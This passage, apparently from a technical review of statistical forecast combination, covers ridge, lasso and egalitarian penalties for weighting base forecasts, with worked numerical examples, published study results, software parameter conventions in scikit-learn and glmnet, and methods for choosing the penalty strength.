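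(λ − 0.8) / (λ + 4.2)

The free weight on B is negative when λ is below 0.8, because B's error covariance with A, 4.8, is then larger than A's variance plus the penalty, 4 + λ. At λ = 1 the free weight on B is 0.03, so ridge gives the same weights with or without the constraint. A forecaster who has to estimate the covariances cannot know the threshold of 0.8, so the constraint is still useful for preventing negative weights that arise by chance.

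### Shares first, then the total

The table shows the non-negative ridge solution for the example, with the total and the shares listed separately.

| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Total | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.9996 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.9996 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.9992 | 4.18 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.996 | 4.48 |
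| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.967 | 14.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 2,502 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 100 the shares become nearly equal, while the total falls by less than half a percent. Only at much larger values does the total shrink, and it halves near λ = 30,000. With shares pᵢ, the total is

s = M / (M + V + λ Σᵢ pᵢ²)

When the K shares are equal, the sum of their squares is 1/K, so the penalty noticeably changes the total weight only when λ/K is comparable with M, which is 10,000 here. The shares change once λ is comparable with the error variances and covariances, which lie between 2 and 9. They change at a much smaller λ than the total does because the forecasts are large relative to their errors.

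The effect of the penalty can also be seen in the principal components, which are weighted sums of the forecasts that are uncorrelated with each other. In the example, one component is close to the sum of the three forecasts and has a mean square of about 30,000. The other two are differences between forecasts, with mean squares of 7.5 and 1.3. Ridge without the non-negativity constraint multiplies the least-squares coefficient on a component with mean square d by d/(d + λ). At λ = 10 these factors are 0.9997, 0.43 and 0.12. The component with the factor of 0.12 is mostly A minus B, the part of the split that past data determine worst.

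Every increase in λ raises the error in the table because the table assumes a known covariance matrix, which leaves no estimation error for the penalty to reduce. Suppose instead that we estimate the weights from 20 past periods for two equally accurate forecasts, with error variances of 4 and an error correlation of 0.95. Without a penalty, the standard error of each weight is 0.70. The difference between the forecasts has a variance of only 0.4, so λ = 1 multiplies the estimated deviation from equal weights by 0.4/(0.4 + 2), or one sixth. This reduces the standard error to about 0.12 and adds no bias, because equal weights are the best ones here.

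In 1996, Merz and Pazzani used principal components to get weights ranging from nearly equal to unconstrained. They regressed the outcome on the first few components, choosing the number by cross-validation. Keeping only the first component gives nearly equal weights, because that component captures what the models agree on. Keeping all of them gives ordinary least squares. They combined neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With 50 networks on the cpu dataset, the average error was 38.6 for the simple average, 238 for least squares, 191 for ridge and 40.8 for their method. Ridge probably did poorly there because its penalty was too small. A larger penalty would have evened out the weights. On two other datasets, equal weights were too restrictive, and the method chose less equal ones.

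### When the two stages overlap

With an intercept, M is only the variance of the outcome. If that variance is 25, the weights sum to 0.77 at λ = 10 and the mean squared error is 3.82, compared with 3.11 without a penalty. At λ = 100, when the shares are nearly equal, the sum falls to 0.40 and the error rises to 9.7. The same happens without an intercept when the quantity being forecast is small, such as a growth rate of one or two percent. In both cases, no value of λ evens out the shares without also shrinking the sum.

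Ridge also evens out the weights, so the forecasts must be in the same units. In the earlier example, A forecasts energy use per half-hour and B and C per hour, so A needs twice the weight to contribute as much as B or C, and its ridge penalty is four times as large. As λ grows, and with the contributions rescaled to total one, A's share of the combined forecast tends to a ninth instead of a third, and the error variance tends to 5.07 instead of 4.40. Diebold and Shin see no need to standardise forecasts before a penalised regression, because forecasts of the same quantity normally share their units.

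### Solving non-negative ridge with extra rows of data

A program for non-negative least squares can also solve non-negative ridge if the forecaster adds one artificial row per base model below the T rows of real data. In the row for model i, that model's forecast is √(Tλ), and the other forecasts and the outcome are zero.

The squared error in that row is Tλwᵢ². The sum of squared errors over the longer table is therefore

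Σₜ (yₜ − Σᵢ wᵢ fₜᵢ)² + Tλ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Dividing the longer table's sum of squared errors by 2T gives the ridge objective exactly, so the non-negative least-squares weights for the longer table are the non-negative ridge weights for the original one. With 20 periods and λ = 1, the three extra rows for A, B and C contain 4.47 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the regression has an intercept, its column must be zero in the extra rows, or the penalty will apply to the intercept too.

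Lawson and Hanson's algorithm therefore works for ridge too. The extra rows also guarantee a unique solution, even if two models always agree on the real data or there are more models than periods, because no model's forecasts in those rows are a weighted sum of the others'.

### Making equal weights the target

Ordinary ridge gets close to equal weights on the way to zero. Several methods name equal weights as the destination. The version that Diebold and Shin call egalitarian ridge chooses the weights that

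minimise  (1/2T) Σₜ (yₜ − Σᵢ wᵢ fₜᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows the result approaches the simple average. In the running example the shares are the same as under ordinary ridge at every λ, because for a given total weight the two penalties differ only by a constant. But the total weight never falls below 0.9995, so the mean squared error at λ = 30,000 is 4.40, compared with 2,502 under ordinary ridge.

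Standard ridge software can fit this version. The forecaster subtracts the simple average of the forecasts from the outcome, runs an ordinary ridge regression of the difference on the forecasts, and adds 1/K to each coefficient. If the weights must be non-negative, the software must allow a lower limit of −1/K on each coefficient in that regression. Alternatively, the forecaster can keep the extra rows described above and replace their zero outcomes with √(Tλ)/K.

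The result of a very strong penalty depends on the target towards which it shrinks the weights. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) combines a direct forecast of a series with indirect ones derived from related series, such as the totals it belongs to. As the penalty grows, shrinking the indirect weights towards zero approaches the bottom-up method, which ignores the indirect forecasts. Shrinking them towards equality approaches an average of all the forecasts.

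Elliott (2011) shows in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that the simple average is the best combination with weights that sum to one if and only if every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. Equal variances and equal covariances meet this condition, but they aren't required. In the running example the row sums are 10.8, 15.8 and 13, so equal weights are not the best. Ridge adds λ to each row sum, which makes the relative differences between them smaller.

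Elliott also considers errors that consist of a shock common to all forecasters plus an individual part. If the individual parts have no common factor of their own, the error of the simple average approaches that of the best weights as the number of forecasts grows. This error structure is plausible for professional forecasters, who all miss the same surprises, but less so for a set of models in which some are much worse than others.

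### Moving part of the way

Diebold and Pauly (1990), in *The use of prior information in forecast combination*, shrank least-squares weights towards equality without forcing them to be equal. They treated equal weights as a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing the data, and combined it with the regression estimates ŵᵢ. In the form that Diebold and Shin give, the result is

wᵢ = 1/K + δ (ŵᵢ − 1/K)

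where δ lies between 0 and 1. A firm prior gives δ = 0 and the simple average, while a very weak prior gives δ = 1 and least squares.

Diebold and Pauly used a prior from Arnold Zellner, which is equivalent to a penalty on the average squared difference between the combined forecast and the simple average. If the penalty has strength λ, δ is 1/(1 + λ). As Elliott points out, every weight therefore moves the same fraction of the way towards equal weights, whereas ridge moves the badly determined parts of the split further. In the example, δ = 0.5 turns the free weights of 0.98, −0.19 and 0.21 into 0.66, 0.07 and 0.27.

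*Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* justifies stopping part of the way as a compromise between the estimation error of fitted weights and the bias of equal ones. In the running example, with weights that sum to one and normal, independent errors, the expected error variance is

3.44 + 0.96 (1 − δ)² + E δ²

Here 0.96 is the difference in error variance between the simple average (4.40) and the best weights (3.44), and E is the expected error variance added by estimating the weights. With 10 past periods, E is 0.98 and the best δ is 0.49. This gives an expected error variance of 3.93, compared with 4.42 for the estimated weights and 4.40 for the simple average. With 20 periods, the best δ is 0.70, which gives 3.72, compared with 3.84 for the estimated weights. With 100 periods, the best δ is 0.93 and the gain over the estimated weights almost disappears.

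A forecaster does not know these quantities and has to estimate δ. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) also mixes estimated and equal weights in a proportion set by the data. It starts from the fact that, when the weights sum to one, the combined forecast's mean squared error equals the weighted average of the individual forecasts' mean squared errors minus a term for how much the forecasts disagree. For weights of 7/9 on A and 2/9 on C, the weighted average is 5.11 and the disagreement term is 1.56, which gives 3.56, as before.

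The prior can also be put on the covariance matrix. As Wang and colleagues describe, Clemen and Winkler averaged the inverse of the estimated matrix with the inverse of a prior matrix. They gave the prior as much weight as a chosen number of past periods. If the prior matrix has equal variances and equal covariances, a strong prior again leads to the simple average.

### Lasso penalties with equal weights in them

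Diebold and Shin also replace the squares in the egalitarian penalty with absolute values:

λ Σᵢ |wᵢ − 1/K|

This egalitarian lasso sets some weights to exactly 1/K, just as the ordinary lasso sets some to exactly zero. In the running example with λ = 0.5, C's weight is exactly 1/3, while A gets 0.53 and B gets 0.14. From about λ = 0.83, all three weights are practically equal. Diebold and Shin object that this penalty selects in the wrong direction, because it keeps every forecaster in the combination, including redundant ones.

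Their partially egalitarian lasso uses two penalties, one towards zero and one towards equality among the forecasts that remain:

λ₁ Σᵢ |wᵢ| + λ₂ Σᵢ |wᵢ − 1/k|

where k is the number of weights that are not zero. With λ₂ = 0 it is the ordinary lasso, and with a very large λ₂ it averages the surviving forecasts. The combined objective is hard to minimise, because whenever a weight reaches zero, k changes and the target for all the other weights jumps. Diebold and Shin therefore use the two-step version described earlier, with lasso selection first and shrinkage towards 1/k second. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) applies the same two steps to forecasts of how much prices fluctuate.

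In the running example, the lasso keeps A and C. An egalitarian ridge in the second step lowers A's share from 0.78 at λ = 0 to 0.73 at λ = 1, and towards 0.50 as λ grows. The error variance rises from 3.56 at λ = 0 towards 4.25 for large λ.

Diebold and Shin tested the methods on one-year-ahead growth forecasts by 23 participants in the European Central Bank's survey, with weights estimated on up to 20 quarters. For each method they used the λ that was best in hindsight.

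| Method | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.50 |
| Ridge | 1.51 |
| Lasso | 1.52 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.50 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 1.50 |
| Partially egalitarian lasso | 1.40 |

The egalitarian methods only matched the simple average because their best λ was so large that they reproduced it. The gain of the partially egalitarian lasso came from dropping about 20 of the 23 forecasters. But with only 65 quarters, the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and someone forecasting in real time would not have known the best λ. The selection did not simply follow past accuracy. The forecaster ranked 22nd of 23 over the whole period was selected in 25 quarters, almost as often as the most accurate one, who was selected in 27. A forecaster with a poor record can still add something the others lack, but estimation error could also produce this pattern.

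### Ridge with non-negative weights that sum to one

If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, ordinary ridge already shrinks them towards equal weights. The sum of (wᵢ − 1/K)² then equals the sum of wᵢ² minus 1/K, so the ridge penalty and a penalty on distance from equal weights differ by a constant and give the same weights.

Diebold and colleagues use this for probability forecasts, where each forecaster reports a probability for every range of outcomes. They choose the weights that

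minimise  − Σₜ log (Σᵢ wᵢ pₜᵢ) + λ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

where pₜᵢ is the probability that forecaster i gave to the outcome that occurred. The sum-to-one rule is essential here, because without it the fit would improve without limit as the weights grew. With λ = 0 the constraints alone tend to leave only a few forecasters with positive weights. The penalty is there to bring the others back, and a very large λ gives every forecaster 1/K. A weight can still be zero at a moderate λ, but this becomes less likely as λ increases.

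They also propose a penalty of −λ Σᵢ log wᵢ. It grows without limit as any weight approaches zero, so every forecaster keeps some weight. Among weights that sum to one, it is smallest when they are equal, so a large λ again leads to the simple average. In the running example, with this penalty added to half the error variance, λ = 0.1 gives B a weight of 0.09, whereas ridge leaves B at zero until λ reaches 0.8. The penalty can also be read as a Bayesian prior that puts all its probability on non-negative weights that sum to one.

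### Ninety forecasts of large losses

Taylor and Wang tested ridge under the same constraints on a much larger set of models, which forecast two measures of risk for the next day's return on a share index. Value-at-risk is the level that the return falls below on 2.5% of days, and expected shortfall is the average return on those days.

They gave each of the 90 models one weight for value-at-risk and another for the gap between the two measures. Each set of weights is non-negative and sums to one, so there are 178 free weights. Their objective is

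average score + λ₁ Σᵢ vᵢ² + λ₂ Σᵢ gᵢ²

where vᵢ are the value-at-risk weights, gᵢ are the gap weights, and the score is a loss function that measures the accuracy of both forecasts together. Zero penalties give the weights with the best past score, and very large ones give the simple average. Taylor and Wang added the penalties to reduce overfitting with so many weights. They set λ₁ and λ₂ by fitting on 75% of each estimation window and checking on the remaining 25%.

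Taylor and Wang tested the combinations on six share indices, using 1,800 days that they had not used for fitting. The table shows each combination's percentage improvement over a simple benchmark, averaged over the indices and five scoring rules. They also repeated the test with smaller, deliberately varied sets of models and with a shorter estimation window.

| Models | Window (days) | Simple average | No penalty | Ridge penalty |
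|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,800 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| 27 | 1,800 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| 14 | 1,800 | 14.0 | 14.9 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| 90 | 900 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| 27 | 900 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 14 | 900 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| 6 | 900 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

In six of the eight cases, the ridge result lies between those of the simple average and the unpenalised weights. In the other two, with 27 and 14 models and the shorter window, ridge beat both. With 90 models, ridge had a better average rank than the unpenalised weights among the 20 methods compared (7.5 against 8.9 with the longer window), although its average improvement was slightly smaller. It also did slightly worse in tests of whether the forecasts matched the frequency and timing of large losses, which rejected the ridge forecasts for one index on two of the four criteria and never rejected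 the unpenalised ones.

The ridge penalty made little difference because the two constraints already rule out extreme weights. Equal weights may also have been a poor target. With 90 models, combinations that predicted larger losses than the simple average performed well, which suggests that the models as a group understated the risk. Shrinking towards their average moves the combined forecast towards that shared error.

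### Targets other than equal weights

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, replace 1/K with a prior weight qᵢ for each forecaster, usually based on past accuracy. Their method does not regress outcomes on forecasts. In its simplest form, it chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and

minimise  Σᵢ wᵢ² dᵢ² + λ Σᵢ (wᵢ − qᵢ)²

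where dᵢ is the distance between forecaster i's current forecast and the centre of all the current forecasts. The first term lowers the weight of forecasts far from the consensus, and the penalty brings in past performance. The reason for using both is that an outlying forecast may be a mistake or may rest on private information, and a good record helps to tell these apart. The method also works when forecasters have track records of different lengths.

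When λ is very large, the weights are close to the prior weights, which produce the simple average only if they are equal. With equal prior weights, each weight is proportional to 1/(dᵢ² + λ), so λ is again in effect added to every variance. For example, forecasts of 100, 103 and 109 have an average of 104. With λ = 0, the forecast of 103 gets a weight of 0.91. With λ = 10, the three weights are 0.24, 0.58 and 0.18, and with λ = 100 they are 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30.

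The first term depends on a fragile estimate. Su and colleagues derive it by assuming that the forecasts are independent draws from one distribution. All forecasts then have the same variance, so equal weights would minimise the variance of the combination. The weights differ only because the method estimates each variance from a single deviation, so a forecast that lands near the centre by luck looks precise. Su and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the extra error from combining a limited number of forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/K or faster, the same guarantee as for the simple average. The method beat its benchmarks in two empirical studies, but the proof does not show that it should beat the simple average.

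## Setting the penalty strength

The penalty strength λ is measured in the squared units of the data, so λ = 1 can't be interpreted without knowing those units. Suppose a forecaster multiplies every forecast and outcome by c, for example by switching from tonnes to kilograms. For any given weights, the squared errors become c² times as large, but the penalty stays the same because it depends only on the weights. To get the old weights back, the forecaster must multiply λ by c². This holds for both the lasso and ridge.

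In the running example, λ = 1 is a negligible lasso penalty because the mean square of the outcome, M, is 10,000. If the forecaster records the same quantity in thousands, the outcomes are around 0.1 and M is 0.01. The lasso then sets every weight to zero when λ is 0.01 or more, so at λ = 1 the combined forecast is always zero. With ridge at λ = 1, the weights sum to 0.03. A λ of 0.000001 would give the original weights.

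This rule fails for regressions on logarithms, because a change of units adds a constant to each logarithm. With no intercept, shrinking the total weight pulls every forecast towards 1 in whatever unit the data use. For example, a lasso penalty of λ = 1 lowers a forecast of 100 to about 80. If the data are in thousands, the same penalty raises that forecast from 0.1 to about 0.154, which is 154 in the original unit.

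### What the software means by λ

Published settings also depend on how the software writes the objective. The table compares *Lasso* and *Ridge* from the Python library scikit-learn with the R package glmnet, which fits both. SSE is the sum of squared errors over T rows, and the last column converts each setting to the λ of the stacking objective.

| Software | Fit term | Penalty term | Equivalent λ |
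|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, lasso | SSE/(2T) | alpha × Σ\|wᵢ\| | alpha |
| scikit-learn, ridge | SSE | alpha × Σwᵢ² | alpha/T |
| glmnet, lasso | SSE/(2T) | lambda × Σ\|wᵢ\| | lambda |
| glmnet, ridge | SSE/(2T) | lambda/2 × Σwᵢ² | lambda, if the outcome has a variance of one |

In scikit-learn, alpha is the penalty strength and defaults to 1 for both the lasso and ridge. For ridge, an alpha of 1 is equivalent to λ = 0.05 with 20 rows and 0.002 with 480, so the penalty weakens as rows are added. In glmnet, lambda is the penalty strength, and alpha sets the mix of the two penalties, from 0 for ridge to 1 for the lasso.

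By default, glmnet standardises the inputs before the fit and converts the coefficients back afterwards. R Documentation's *fit a GLM with lasso or elasticnet regularization* suggests users may not want this when the inputs share the same units, as base forecasts do. The scikit-learn functions do not standardise.

glmnet also rescales the outcome to a variance of one. If only the outcome changes scale, the lasso's λ must change in proportion but ridge's λ must stay the same, so no single conversion is right for both. The documentation therefore advises supplying an outcome with a variance of one when comparing results with other software. In a stack without an intercept, the forecaster can do this by dividing the outcomes and all the forecasts by the same number, without subtracting the mean.

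By default, scikit-learn and glmnet include an intercept and allow negative weights. For a non-negative stack without an intercept, the options are `positive=True` and `fit_intercept=False` in scikit-learn, and `lower.limits=0`, `intercept=FALSE` and usually `standardize=FALSE` in glmnet. In *Getting Equivalent Results from glmnet and CVXR*, Fu and Narasimhan answer users who ask why glmnet and a general optimisation package disagree. They explain that the results match only if both programs solve exactly the same problem.

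### A study that set λ = 1 for both penalties

Li and Ruan combined 13 forecasts of monthly tourist numbers with lasso and with ridge regression, both with non-negative weights, no intercept and a penalty strength of 1. If they used raw visitor counts, neither penalty had any practical effect. Their interval scores imply that Hawaii, the smallest of their 20 destinations, averaged about 1,200 visitors a month in the year to July 2024. M is therefore at least 1.4 million, so the lasso would lower the total weight by less than one part in a million. The effect would be even smaller for larger destinations.

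A ridge penalty of 1 would affect the weights only if some difference between the base forecasts varied by as little as about one visitor a month. Both methods should therefore give the same weights and errors as non-negative least squares.

On the 24 months used to fit the weights, the reported mean absolute percentage error was 0.0961 for the lasso and 0.1051 for ridge, and the root mean squared errors were 79,550 and 80,361. Because these errors differ, the two models cannot both be fully converged fits to the same raw counts.

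One possible explanation is that Li and Ruan transformed the data first. If they took logarithms, for example, a lasso penalty of 1 would lower a forecast of 100,000 visitors by about 8%. If they instead fitted each destination separately in thousands of visitors, the same penalty would remove about two thirds of the total weight for Hawaii and almost none of it for Hong Kong. They do not mention scaling the data before the regressions or name the software they used.

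A fit may also have stopped too early. The lasso in scikit-learn stops when no weight changes by more than 0.0001 times the largest weight in one pass and the dual gap, an upper limit on how far the objective is above its minimum, is at most 0.0001 times the mean square of the outcome. In the running example, the limit on the dual gap is 1.0, which is large compared with the minimum of half the mean squared error, 1.78. With λ = 1 and the forecasts in the order A, B, C, the program would stop after about 900 passes with weights of about 0.875 on A and 0.125 on C, instead of the correct 0.78 and 0.22. This would raise the mean squared error only slightly, from 3.55 to 3.64.

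An early stop in the lasso alone would normally raise its squared error, but the lasso had the lower error of the two, so an early stop would have to involve the ridge fit. scikit-learn uses a different stopping rule for non-negative ridge, based on the size of the gradient, which also depends on the units. Li and Ruan have published their code, so both regressions could be rerun with λ = 0 to show whether the penalty or the fitting caused the difference.

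Stopping rules vary a lot in strictness. Fu and Narasimhan set their tolerance to 10⁻¹² for their comparison, while glmnet's default is 10⁻⁷.

### How the error changes as λ rises

The expected squared error of the combined forecast has three parts. The first is the error that would remain with the best possible weights. The second comes from bias, because the penalty moves the average weights away from the best ones. The third comes from variance, because the estimated weights differ from sample to sample. A larger λ increases the bias part and usually reduces the variance part.

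When the penalty strength λ is zero, lasso and ridge both give the non-negative least squares weights. As λ rises, the weights shrink toward zero, and so does the combined forecast. Along the way, the ridge weights become nearly equal to one another.

The case of two forecasts whose weights sum to one shows how ridge trades bias against variance. Let D be the variance of the difference between the forecasts, V the error variance at the best weights, and δ the distance of the best weight from one half. Ridge multiplies the estimated distance from one half by

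k = D / (D + 2λ)

The error added to V is then about

D δ² (1 − k)² + k² V / T

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. The sum is smallest when

λ = V / (2 T δ²)

The best penalty is larger when the forecasts have larger errors, when the history is shorter, and when the best weights are closer to equal.

For A and C, V is 3.56, D is 9 and the best weight on C is 0.22, so δ is 0.28. The best λ is about 2.3 with 10 past periods, 1.2 with 20, and 0.23 with 100. The table shows the expected errors for 20 periods, including the effect of the total shrinking at large λ. The table leaves out the non-negativity constraint, which would change the unpenalised weights in only about 6% of samples.

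| λ | Ridge: added by bias | Ridge: added by variance | Ridge: mean squared error | Lasso: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 3.90 | 3.74 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 4.44 | 4.73 |
| 1,000 | 23.3 | 0.00 | 26.9 | 103.7 |

Ridge at its best λ lowers the error by only 1%. The lasso does not lower it noticeably at any λ.

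The possible gain is small because there is little variance to remove. Each freely estimated weight adds about V/T to the error variance, which is 5% of V with 20 periods. A good penalty can remove only part of this. The penalty matters much more when there are many weights and few rows. With 13 weights that sum to one and 24 independent rows, the same rule gives an increase of about 50%, before any reduction from the non-negativity constraint. The rule understates the increase in such extreme cases.

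### Choosing λ from past data

According to *Elastic Net Regularization Paths for All Generalized Linear Models* (2021), analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation and keep the value with the smallest error. For forecasts, the data that test a value of λ should come after the data that fitted the weights. With five rolling windows of past forecasts, the forecaster can do this as follows:

1. For every candidate λ, fit the weights on windows 1 to 3 and measure the error in window 4.
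2. Fit the weights again on windows 1 to 4 and measure the error in window 5.
3. Average the two errors for each λ and pick the λ with the lowest average.
4. Fit the final weights on all five windows with that λ.

A single window does not allow a proper test of this kind because its first weeks contain only short-horizon forecasts and its last weeks only long-horizon ones. Splitting it by date therefore also splits it by horizon.

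The error of the chosen λ underestimates future error, because the forecaster picked that λ for its low error on the same data. Langaas (2023), in *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*, recommends a second, outer round of cross-validation around the whole stacking procedure, with about 20 folds when the sample is small. In Langaas's example with 150 housing records, the stack had a mean squared error of 0.077 in the outer round, compared with 0.074 for the best base model. For forecasts, the outer test should again use later periods.

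### The grid of candidate values

For the lasso with non-negative weights and no intercept, the smallest λ that sets every weight to zero is the largest average product of a base forecast and the outcome, which is 10,000 in the running example. By default, glmnet tries 100 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from this λ down to a ten-thousandth of it, or a hundredth if there are more base forecasts than rows.

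In the example this grid runs from 10,000 to 1, and each value is 9% below the previous one. Half of the values are above 100, where the combined forecast is at least 1% too low and the mean squared error is at least 1.0 higher than without a penalty. The forecaster should also try λ = 0, which is non-negative least squares and may well be the best choice.

Ridge needs a different grid because no finite λ makes its weights exactly zero. According to R Documentation, glmnet starts its ridge grid from the largest λ it would use for a penalty that is 0.1% lasso. Applied to the unscaled objective in the example, this gives a grid from 10 million down to 1,000. The weights are already nearly equal at λ values well below 1,000, so this grid misses all the useful values. glmnet rescales the outcome, which changes these figures, but the forecaster should still check that the lowest value is small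 compared with the base forecasts' error variances. In the example, a grid from 0.01 to 100, plus zero, would cover the range from almost no penalty to almost equal weights.

### Random folds on pooled series

Godahewa and colleagues pooled all their series and horizons in one lasso and chose λ by 10-fold cross-validation. If the folds are random, as they are in glmnet unless the user assigns them, rows from the same series end up in both the training and held-out data. When one week of an M4 series is held out, about 11 of the other 12 weeks would be in the training data. Because the errors within a series are correlated, the weights fit errors that also appear in the held-out week, so cross-validation underestimates the harm from overfitting and tends to choose too small a λ.

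The effect is probably small for the M4 data. Even if each of the 359 series counted as only one independent row, estimating four weights would add only about 1% to the error variance, so random folds could hide little overfitting. The effect would be much larger for a pooled regression with 13 weights and 20 series, such as one on Li and Ruan's data. If the errors were almost perfectly correlated within each series, there would be only about 20 independent rows, and random folds would hide most of the error added by estimating the weights.

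Users of glmnet can assign the folds with `foldid`, for example by putting all the rows of a series in the same fold. This prevents leakage within a series, but not leakage from shocks that affect many series in the same weeks, such as a holiday or a strike. Giving each window its own fold prevents the second kind, but glmnet still trains on later windows to predict earlier ones. A strictly time-ordered test needs a separate loop like the four steps above.

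### The one-standard-error rule

The lowest point of a cross-validation curve is uncertain, so glmnet also reports the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. By default, glmnet uses this λ for predictions from a cross-validated fit. The SuperLearner package, which Langaas uses for stacking, instead takes the λ with the lowest error when it fits a lasso as a base model.

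The rule suits ordinary regressions with many irrelevant inputs, where a larger λ removes more of them, but in a non-negative lasso stack a larger λ mainly lowers the forecast. With 20 test periods in the running example, the standard error of the measured mean squared error is about 1.1. The rule would then choose a λ of about 106, which makes every combined forecast 1.1% too low.

The rule gives a more sensible result with ridge. The same calculation for A, B and C gives a λ of about 150, where the weights are nearly equal and sum to 0.995. So the rule gives weights close to the simple average unless the data give clear evidence against it. Egalitarian ridge would avoid the small shortfall in the sum of the weights.

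### Short windows and fixed defaults

A short validation window gives a noisy choice of λ because different values produce similar forecasts. In the earlier ridge combination of A and C, using the average weights for each λ, the true mean squared error is 0.31 lower at λ = 1 than at λ = 10. But the difference between the two squared errors in a single week has a standard deviation of about 1.65. Over 13 independent weeks, the average difference has a standard error of 0.46, so λ = 10 looks better in about a quarter of windows. It would take about 115 independent weeks for the true difference to reach two standard errors.

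Pooling many series helps if their errors are not too similar. In this example, a wrong choice of λ also does little harm, because the error is only about 5% higher at λ = 10 than at λ = 1.

When λ can't be estimated reliably from the data, a fixed value may work just as well. The simplest is zero, which gives non-negative least squares. Langaas calls this the most popular way to combine models, and it is the default in the SuperLearner package. Another package, H2O, defaults to a regression with non-negative weights and searches for λ only if the user supplies a validation set. In Langaas's example, H2O's fit used a λ of 0.00008, which is practically no penalty.

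A fixed ridge penalty above zero is defensible if it is tied to the size of the errors. The ridge setting alpha in scikit-learn equals λ times T, and its best value for A and C is 23 for any length of history. The default of 1 would be too weak here, and could be far too strong if the data were in other units. A forecaster who does not know the best weights can guess how far they are from equal. With two models and a guess of δ = 0.25, the formula gives an alpha of eight times the error variance of the combination, which the forecaster can estimate from past errors. With 20 periods, that makes λ about 1.4 for A and C, close to the best value of 1.2.

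In *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, Vassend (2026) also argues for a fixed penalty. Vassend found that stacking can do badly on small datasets even with a penalty, and proposes a method that combines probability forecasts using non-negative weights that sum to one. The method penalises weights for differing from a set of prior weights, which are lower for models whose fit to their training data overstates their accuracy. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.

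Vassend sets the strength of this penalty to 1 instead of tuning it. The reason is a requirement that the method choose the same model as ordinary model selection if it could choose only one. Vassend proves that only a strength of 1 meets this requirement. In a simulation, values above 1 did somewhat better with small samples and worse with larger ones.

The constant works across datasets because the fit is measured by the logarithm of the probabilities, so changing the units doesn't affect the weights. With squared errors it does, so the forecaster has to scale the penalty to the data. The log fit is also a sum over observations, so the penalty has less influence as data accumulate, as in scikit-learn's ridge. In Vassend's simulation, equal prior weights did much worse than prior weights based on how much each model's accuracy was overstated. But Vassend's method fits the weights on the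 models' training data, so the prior has to correct for overfitting. A stack fitted on held-out outcomes already gets that correction from the validation window.

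## How accurate the combined forecasts have been

Published tests of stacked forecasts give conflicting results. On one solar power dataset, combining forecasts with fitted weights gave an error 17% below that of the simple average. In a study of Walmart sales, a stacking regression had an error more than six times that of the simple average. Much of the difference is due to how many independent past observations the forecaster has for each weight.

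### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson (2004) combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries. They found, as many others had, that the simple average often beats weights estimated from past data, and they named this the "forecast combination puzzle". It is puzzling because a regression could choose equal weights, so the best weights can never be worse than equal ones.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the pattern to estimation error. If the best weights are nearly equal, the simple average loses almost no accuracy by ignoring past performance, while a regression adds error by estimating the weights. They advise forecasters who want unequal weights to base them on each forecast's error variance and ignore the covariances. Claeskens and colleagues (2016) add that the usual theory treats the best weights as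 fixed, whereas estimated weights vary with the sample, which can bias the combined forecast even when every base forecast is unbiased. The proof that the best weights beat equal ones therefore does not apply to estimated weights.

A short calculation gives the break-even point. Suppose a forecaster estimates p free weights by least squares from T independent past periods, with normal errors and models that never change. If V is the error variance at the best weights, the expected error variance with estimated weights is V × (T − 1)/(T − p − 1). Let G be the proportion by which the simple average's error variance exceeds V. The estimated weights then do better on average only if

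G > p / (T − p − 1)

With ten free weights, the requirement is as follows.

| Past periods | Periods per weight | How much higher the simple average's error variance must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 111% |
| 50 | 5 | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% |

In the running example G is 28%, so with two free weights the estimated weights are more accurate than equal weights once there are at least 11 past periods. When the two forecasts are equally accurate, G is zero, and no amount of data makes the estimated weights more accurate than equal weights.

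The old results on economic forecasts fit this calculation. Clemen and Winkler fitted four free weights to 20 quarters of data, so least squares could be expected to beat the simple average only if the average's error variance was at least 27% above that of the best weights. A gap that large was unlikely because their four econometric models made very similar errors, and least squares did worse than the simple average in seven of the eight comparisons.

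Constraints and penalties lower the threshold because they limit how far the weights can move. The threshold is higher when past observations are not independent, as is common, because a thousand rows may then contain only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. It is also higher when the models' relative accuracy changes between the past data and the forecast period.

### Ridge regression without constraints

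Su and colleagues tested a plain stacking regression with very few observations per weight. They used forecasts from the M5 competition, in which teams forecast daily unit sales at Walmart. They took the highest-ranked teams' 28-day forecasts for 154 series, each a total over many products, such as the sales of one store. They fitted the weights on the first 21 days and tested the combined forecasts on the last seven. They measured error with RMSSE, the root mean squared error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales.

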